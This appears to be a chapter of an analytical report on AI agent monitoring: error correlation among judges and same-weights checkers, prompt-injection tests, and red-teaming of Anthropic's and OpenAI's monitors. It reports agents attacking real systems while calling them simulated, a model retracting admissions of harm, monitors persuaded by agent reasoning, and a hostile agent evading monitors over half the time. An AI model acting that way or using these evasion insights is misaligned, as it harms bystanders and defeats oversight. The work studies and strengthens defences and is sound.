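*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for a panel of ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges were five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. Their average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

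Stronger judges were right more often but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight model.

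Part of that 0.56 may come from mislabeled test examples. Competent judges will all be marked wrong on an example with the wrong label, and when judges err on only 7% to 9% of examples, a few bad labels can account for a good share of their errors. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten small models, but those models make so many errors that bad labels have less effect on their results.

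The panel with the highest effective number is also not always the best choice, because independent errors help only if there aren't too many of them. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but majority voting was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the trio whose effective number was 1.4. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the trio.

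#### Accuracy against independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put accuracy and independence into one equation. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

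The covariance formula also applies to single errors. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.28 raises this to about 2.3%. The worst case is 5%, when the weaker model makes every error the better one makes.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models using both written answers and activation probes. For a fair comparison, they set both methods to say "true" equally often. In pairs of models, both written answers accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1%. This improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated between models as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

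Pairing models from different families (Llama with Qwen, say) lowered the correlation but hardly changed the rate of joint errors, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing who made the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must have made an error. For an agent, a developer could ask a checker whether the user authorised a deletion and, in a separate call, whether the deletion went beyond what the user authorised. If the checker says yes to both, it is unreliable on that case. The method can't detect a checker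 whose answers are consistent with each other but wrong, which is the more likely failure when the agent and its checker both misread a request.

A different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's doubtful cases to a language model saved money, but the judges shared so many errors that it gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. On graded scales, all the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters, so some of the shared "errors" may only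 reflect different marking conventions.

None of these experiments tested monitors of agents. They show that independence is a poor default assumption, but a developer can't use them to determine the correlation between a particular agent and its monitor.

### What two copies share

A checker with the agent's weights has the same traits from training, most obviously the same gaps in knowledge. If the model never learned that an unusual option makes a command delete files permanently, neither copy will detect the danger. The copies also share dispositions, such as how readily they treat a vague request as permission, and weaknesses to particular inputs, so a file that misleads the agent may also mislead a checker that reads it.

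A checker with the agent's weights can have a different conversation, job and evidence from the agent. Models are more lenient towards an action that appears in their own turn, and judging the action in a fresh context removes this self-attribution bias. Anthropic's study of the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations suggests that a fresh context can remove other pressures too.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet during a hacking exercise, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described what it saw as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the session, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. The agent itself had clearly recognised signs of the real internet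 in 1% of its steps.

The agent and its copies had identical weights, so the model was able to recognise real systems. Some of the gap arose because the copies had to say whether the results were real, while the agent didn't address this in 27% of its steps. But in another 72%, the agent described the results as part of the simulation. Before using such copies as a check, a developer would also need to know how often they mistake simulated results for real ones.

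An agent seems less likely to stop after a long run of its own actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. A checker with a fresh context has no earlier turns of its own to influence it.

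Giving the checker a narrower job can help for a related reason. The agent has to finish the task, and every refusal sets it back, while the checker only has to decide whether one action is allowed. The checker still has any disposition that training put into the shared weights, but it doesn't have the unfinished task that may be activating that disposition in the agent.

#### Evidence can matter more than weights

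In the same incident, a monitor that used a different model from the agent's failed, and changing the evidence it received largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's offline monitor, based on the older Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the transcript because it accepted the agent's explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Auto mode's monitor, which never receives the agent's prose, would have blocked 66%.

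Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the incidents, involving an internal research model, the offline monitor flagged the session only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. Auto mode would have blocked only 7% of that agent's actions, possibly because the session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit. A developer could run the reviewer twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate a session if either run flags it.

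### Attacking a project and calling the attack harmful

The UK's AISI has the most direct evidence of a model judging an action differently from how it behaves. In July 2026, while AISI was testing it on another hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used simulated tools to rebuild the moment before the attack. They started from a summary of the session so far and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

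Mythos 5 needed about four added statements before most of its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements in the summary. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model and the question were the same in both cases, so the usefulness of a same-weights checker depended on how plainly the record answered the question. When the summary contained little evidence, the model's answer usually repeated the mistake in its behaviour, and a check based on that answer would have let the attack through. The answer was usually right when the evidence was clear, even though the agent went on attacking, so a program that acted on the answer would have stopped it.

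Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A checker's prompt should therefore ask about the consequence the developer cares about, and the developer should test several wordings.

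The questions were also asked within a shortened version of the agent's own session, so a checker with a fresh context might do better or worse. Replays of an attack can't measure how often a checker would object to legitimate work.

### The strongest monitor or a different one

OpenAI's March session reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and could be judging agents that ran on the same model. This drew the objection that developers monitor models because they don't fully trust them, so it seems odd to have a model monitor itself. An older or unrelated model would be less likely to share the agent's faults.

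OpenAI replied that the concern was real and collusion needed measuring, but that for now it made sense to rely mainly on its most powerful models as checkers. The misconduct it saw came mostly from agents' determination to finish the task, and catching that depends more on the checker's capability than on its independence from the agent. OpenAI was also running older models over the same sessions, so it didn't have to choose between capability and independence.

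For ordinary failures, there is a strong case for putting a monitor's skill ahead of its independence. An older model may not understand that a series of harmless-looking commands amounts to a sandbox escape, and a monitor that doesn't understand the session will miss harm however independent it is. Two findings also support choosing skill. The trio of leading judges beat a more diverse panel, and probes improved on written answers only because they were more accurate.

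The case for using a different model as the monitor depends on that model really differing from the agent, and an older model from the same developer may not. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was the presence of a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep. The relative frequencies of these arguments were often similar in Mythos 5, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8, though Mythos 5 used them more. This may partly explain why Mythos 5's reasoning so easily convinced a monitor based on Opus 4.8. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could inherit its faults more directly.

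Using both kinds of monitor can prevent more harm than using either alone. In the earlier example, the first checker let harm through in 0.65% of sessions. An older monitor that misses 25% of attempts in every kind of session would, on its own, let harm through in 0.49%. If its errors are independent of the first checker's within each kind of session, and a flag from either is enough to stop the action, the two together would let harm through in 0.16%.

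The false alarms add up too. If the first monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and the older one 3%, together they could flag up to 3.4%. A blocking monitor with that rate would drive users away. The rate could be tolerable in a session review if a third check examined the cases where the two monitors disagreed. So it is probably best to let the strongest model block actions and to run the older ones afterwards, over the whole session.

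### Would a model report itself?

The objection to self-monitoring is strongest if the model has hidden aims. Suppose training has given a model a goal its developer doesn't know about, and an agent running on that model acts to further it. A monitor with the same weights has the same goal, so it may deliberately approve the action if it recognises what the action is for. The two copies wouldn't need to communicate, because each could predict the other's choice by considering what it would do itself.

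In the formula, this means m(x) approaches 1 exactly where a(x) is high, and ordinary testing would barely detect it. If the earlier example also included one session in 10,000 in which the agent is certain to attempt sabotage and the checker is certain to allow it, the checker's average miss rate would rise only from 7.75% to 7.76%. Every one of those attempts would succeed, and a good score on overeager deletions is no evidence that the checker would stop them.

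So far there is little sign of such aims in models that developers haven't deliberately given them. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's March monitor found no scheming in its coding agents. That result alone is weak evidence, because a monitor that shared a hidden aim with the agents would also report no scheming. The evidence is somewhat stronger because other models reviewed the same sessions.

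AISI's replays also provide evidence against a general habit of covering up, at least for harm done in pursuit of a task. Most of the models said that their current plan would harm a real person, which a model trying to protect copies of itself would presumably not do.

Other results are less reassuring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answers were private, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic calls the privacy effect small and found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The effect still matters for monitoring because someone always reads a monitor's verdict.

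A model with a hidden aim can also lie about it, as the untrained model in *Spilling the Beans* did. But the researchers had given that model its hidden aims, so the experiment doesn't show how common such aims are.

Testing is becoming a weaker guide to how models will behave. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. The newer models may have attacked less because they are better behaved or because they are better at recognising tests. The same doubt applies to a monitor that performs well on planted sabotage. For harm of this kind, a developer should give a same-weights monitor's approval almost no weight and rely on limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

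### When to rely on one

A checker with the agent's weights helps when the agent makes a mistake because it is partway through a task, and the record contains enough information to catch it. For example, a fresh copy that reads the user's request and the proposed command can detect that the command deletes branches on a server and that the user never mentioned a server. Because it hasn't been working on the task, it can catch the mistake without knowing more than the agent. It is also easy to obtain and understands the agent's tools as well as the agent does, which an older model may not.

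A checker with the agent's weights helps little when both copies lack the same fact or tend towards the same interpretation. If nothing in the record shows who owns a branch, asking the model five times won't supply the owner's name. At an error correlation of 0.8, which would be unsurprising for copies of one model with one prompt, five votes are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent votes. The developer would do better to have a program look up the owner and pass the result to a single checker, or to deny the agent access to the server.

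People overestimate the safety a same-weights checker provides when they treat its agreement as independent confirmation. If an agent acts wrongly in 2% of cases and its checker has a miss rate of 5%, assuming independence and multiplying the two rates gives one undetected wrong action in 1,000 cases. If the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent, the true figure could be close to one in 50. A company that trusted the first number might give the agent access to production systems and end up less safe than with no checker and tighter permissions.

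A developer can find out which case applies by collecting harmful actions the agent actually took and comparing the checker's miss rate on them with its miss rate on planted ones. A large gap, like the 33% and 8% in the example, means the agent and the checker fail together. People or unrelated monitors have to find the real actions, because a collection assembled by the checker would leave out everything it had missed.

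## How checks hold up against deliberate evasion

Agents make ordinary mistakes often enough that developers can test a checker on real ones. Real attempts to defeat a checker are much rarer, so developers ask people or models to play the attacker. The conclusions they can draw depend on who the attacker is and whether the attacker can change approach after failing.

### An outside attacker needs two failures

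In a prompt injection, the attacker can only plant text and hope that the agent reads it. The attack does harm if the agent follows the text and the checks then let the resulting action through:

chance that an injection succeeds = chance that the agent follows it × chance that the checks miss the resulting action

If 5% of injections fool an agent, and its monitor misses 10% of the actions that follow, one injection in 200 succeeds.

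When the agent itself is trying to get past the monitor, nobody has to fool the agent first, so the same monitor would let through one attempt in ten. The agent also sees each refusal and can respond to it, while an outsider who planted text in a web page usually doesn't learn what the monitor did.

Outsiders attack software all the time, but nobody knows how often a deployed agent would try to evade its monitor. A developer therefore has to test for the two threats separately, and good results against injections are only weak evidence that a check would catch a hostile agent.

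### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against injections, using the versions that were public on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and mode. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done the user irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

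| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | None of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | Nearly all permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access (no sandbox or reviewer) | 19.03% |

These results are good evidence that the attacks rarely work on recent Claude models, but very weak evidence about what auto mode adds, because the attacks almost never succeeded without it. If the 0.09% average without auto mode covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, a second set of 2,160 attempts would have a roughly 14% chance of producing no successes.

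The test is more informative about OpenAI's checks, because the attacks fooled GPT-5.6 Sol often enough that the checks had attacks to stop. The percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks in Full Access mode and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. The reviewer may not account for all of that reduction, since Full Access mode also removes the sandbox.

Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence) if the attempts were independent. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario, so the ten repeats add less information than ten new scenarios would. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the upper limit is about 4%.

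Either limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, which had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Such attacks might carry over more easily to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, which would make the gap between the companies more striking. The test didn't measure how Opus 5 would do against attacks optimised against it with the same effort.

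The comparison has other limits, most of which Anthropic points out. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model more than the full set of safeguards a user might have. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% applies to an older version.

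### Why a recall of 99.3% didn't predict this

OpenAI had reported in April that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injected actions. If 19.03% of attacks lead to a harmful action and Auto-review misses 0.7% of those, about one of the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test should succeed. Trajectory Labs counted 42 successes, which at the same 19.03% rate would mean that Auto-review and the sandbox together missed about 31% of the harmful actions.

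The figures measure different things. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on actions that were certain to reach it and counted how many it denied, so their recall figure leaves out harm that never comes up for review. It also leaves out the financial fraud and credential phishing that Trajectory Labs included. These may be harder to recognise from the action alone, because a payment to a criminal can look much like a payment to a supplier. The agent and the product version also changed between April and July.

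Users who want to know how likely an injection is to cause harm need a test of the whole system, like the one by Trajectory Labs. Such a test can't show which part failed, so engineers improving the reviewer need to know its recall on the cases that reach it.

Scoring rules can also change what a high recall means. OpenAI reports that Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors. The benchmark gives the reviewer credit if it would have rejected any action in the transcript. This rule makes sense if the first refusal leads someone to look at the session. If the agent carries on, as Codex agents usually do after a refusal, the reviewer could get full credit for rejecting a harmless step while approving the harmful one.

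### How much hardening helped

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode so that Anthropic could improve it. In a two-week pilot, Apollo planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more facts about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never saw.

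Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could have fixed the shared ones individually. On the unseen set, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If m is the old miss rate, then

new miss rate ≈ 0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

Anthropic doesn't give m for the unseen attacks alone. If m was also 12% for those, the new rate would be about 7.8%, so the gain on unseen attacks could be nearly as large as the overall gain.

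By the same formula, the changes would make the monitor worse on a set of attacks where the old version missed fewer than about 4%, because the newly missed attacks would outnumber the newly caught ones. Anthropic doesn't report how the hardening affected false alarms. Most of the changes gave the monitor more facts, so they may have reduced false alarms as well, but a monitor can also catch more attacks by blocking more of everything.

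#### What counts as a miss

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes four questions about monitor design that came up during the pilot. Testers also have to answer them before counting misses.

One question is when the monitor should step in. Suppose an agent writes a harmful script early in a session and tries to run it an hour later. A monitor that lets the agent write the script but stops it from running has prevented the harm, yet a tester who scores every action separately would still record a miss for the first step. Apollo points out that developers face a trade-off, because a monitor that steps in early blocks a lot of harmless work, while one that waits has fewer chances to catch the problem.

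Testers also have to decide what counts as a user authorising an action, which destinations are safe for which information, and how much the monitor should see. Two careful testers could decide differently and report different miss rates for the same monitor. This is another reason not to rank auto mode and Auto-review by their published percentages.

Apollo wants to repeat such campaigns whenever a developer ships a new monitor or the models become more dangerous. It has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells a monitoring product and is looking for developers who want their monitors tested. The advice is still sound, because a company can replace the model behind its monitor at any time, and the old miss rate may not apply to the new model.

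### Attackers who adapt

A monitor's miss rate on unseen attacks is still an average over a fixed set that somebody chose in advance, but a determined attacker needs only one attack that works.

Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, and a monitor always stops 93 of them and always misses the other seven. Its miss rate on a test set containing all 100 is 7%, but an attacker who can keep trying different attacks will always succeed eventually.

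Hardening still helps in this example because it makes the search longer. If the monitor misses 12 of the 100 attacks, someone who tries them in random order needs about eight attempts on average to find one that works. If it misses seven, they need about 13. Hardening matters more when refusals are limited. With a limit of three refusals in a row, it reduces the chance of getting through in the first three attempts from about 32% to about 20%. The limit does little against an outsider who develops an attack somewhere else and uses it only once it works.

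A good result against a fixed set of attacks is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of one monitor, as in Apollo's exercise. Testers can estimate what a real attacker could do only if they can watch the monitor's responses and change their approach. Apollo's pilot also included such dynamic testing, but the miss rates Anthropic published come from the planted attacks.

When a team fails to break a monitor, we also need to know how long they worked, how skilled they were and how much they knew about the system before we can conclude much from the result. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because it proves that the monitor had a weakness, whoever found it.

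### When the agent is the attacker

*Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf et al., 2026) found that production monitors failed to stop more than half of the attacks by a persistent adversarial agent in an experimental setting.

This is consistent with Apollo's 7% miss rate, which was measured on planted attacks that couldn't change in response to the monitor. The agent in the October test could continue after a refusal, and a persistent attacker gets many chances to evade even a monitor that rarely misses a single attempt.

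The result is strong evidence about what a capable model could do if it set out to evade these monitors. The attacker was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's customers were already using. The researchers told it to attack, so the result isn't evidence that it would do this in ordinary work. Remedios and colleagues say that most dangerous actions by agents so far have come from overeagerness. They were studying irreversible harm, which a later review of the session would come too late to prevent.

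A developer has to combine that success rate with an estimate of how often an agent will try:

rate of successful evasion = rate at which agents try × chance of success when they do

Suppose an agent would try to evade the checks in one session in a million and succeed in 55% of those attempts. A company that runs ten million sessions would expect five or six successful evasions. If agents never try, the success rate doesn't matter. Tests with a hostile agent can measure only the success rate. How often agents would try is much harder to estimate, particularly if models behave better when they recognise a test.

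METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, explains why a human tester's success against Anthropic's monitors didn't show that models of that time could do the same. A weakness that takes an expert to find may be harmless until models reach the expert's level. This argument is less reassuring when the attacker in the test was a model.

#### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Some weaknesses are only visible from inside a company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of how OpenAI monitors its own agents, carried out by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They wanted to find out how much of the agents' activity was monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitors. They could read the company's code, the monitors' prompts and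 internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that OpenAI hadn't known about. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated the patches.

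The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July, the day after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring while the two worked, but they didn't assess the changes. The findings are therefore better evidence of how well OpenAI had protected itself in the first half of the year than of how its system stood in December. They also concern what an agent could have done, and don't show that any agent did it.

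A developer can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered, and therefore unpatched, by comparing two separate searches. Suppose OpenAI's staff knew of ten weaknesses, and outsiders found eight, four of which were on the staff's list. The outsiders found four of the staff's ten, so perhaps they find about 40% of all weaknesses. If so, there would be about 20 in total. The two groups together know of 14, which leaves about six that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the weaknesses that are easy to spot.

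Rein and Kaufman describe the weaknesses they found as novel. How alarming that is depends partly on how many known weaknesses they also found. If OpenAI already knew about most of what they found, its own search had been fairly thorough, but if it knew about hardly any, there may be many more to find. Their 61-page internal report to OpenAI would be a natural place to include that count.

### What outsiders can check

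Few people get the access that Rein and Kaufman had, and everyone else has to rely on what the companies publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that this isn't enough to judge whether offline monitoring works. Offline monitoring here means session reviewers and the people who examine what those reviewers flag.

Its main criticism of Anthropic is about where the measurement stops. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag transcripts containing synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. In a hypothetical case, a company runs 1,000 such transcripts through its system:

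| Stage | Transcripts remaining |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 900 |
| Sent to a person after later filters | 500 |
| Escalated by that person | 400 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, although only 40% lead to any response. The filters may be justified, since without them reviewers might get more false alarms than they can handle. But a reader who sees only the 90% figure can't tell how many flags the filters discard.

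GovAI criticises OpenAI for judging its monitor against employees' own reports, since staff may notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four numbers:

1. The share of the models' output that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. The share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. The time between an attack and its detection.

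OpenAI's March account partly covers the first and last of these. Its 30-minute figure is the time until an automated review, after which an alert can still wait for a person. Its coverage figure included only coding agents, so it left out evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A breakdown by type of deployment, as GovAI proposes, would have drawn attention to that gap.

If the company mixed synthetic attacks into the real alerts without telling the reviewers, the two middle numbers would measure the staff's performance as well as the software's. Reviewers who know an alert is a drill will probably read it more carefully.

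GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might attempt. It is the hardest to follow because developers have few real attacks to copy. A company can report all four numbers accurately and still learn little if its synthetic attacks are much cruder than real ones would be. Synthetic attacks can also be unrealistic because they are more malicious than a real agent's would be, as Anthropic says Apollo's are.

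#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An independent reviewer can see material that a company keeps from the public, and this sometimes changes the reviewer's opinion of the monitoring. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

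Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

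The Anthropic review was much lighter than the one at OpenAI, and the reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could identify weak arguments and missing evidence but couldn't search the code for weaknesses. A fair comparison of the two companies' monitoring would require the same access to both.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text. Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and some improvement in methodology. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a policy that gives independent evaluators more access.

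If, as they argue, the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, each more capable model weakens the case that it is low, even if the monitoring stays just as good. Anthropic would then have to show that its monitors can stop a model that is able to cause catastrophic harm and is trying to. The October test with a hostile agent suggests that its blocking monitor couldn't yet do so reliably.
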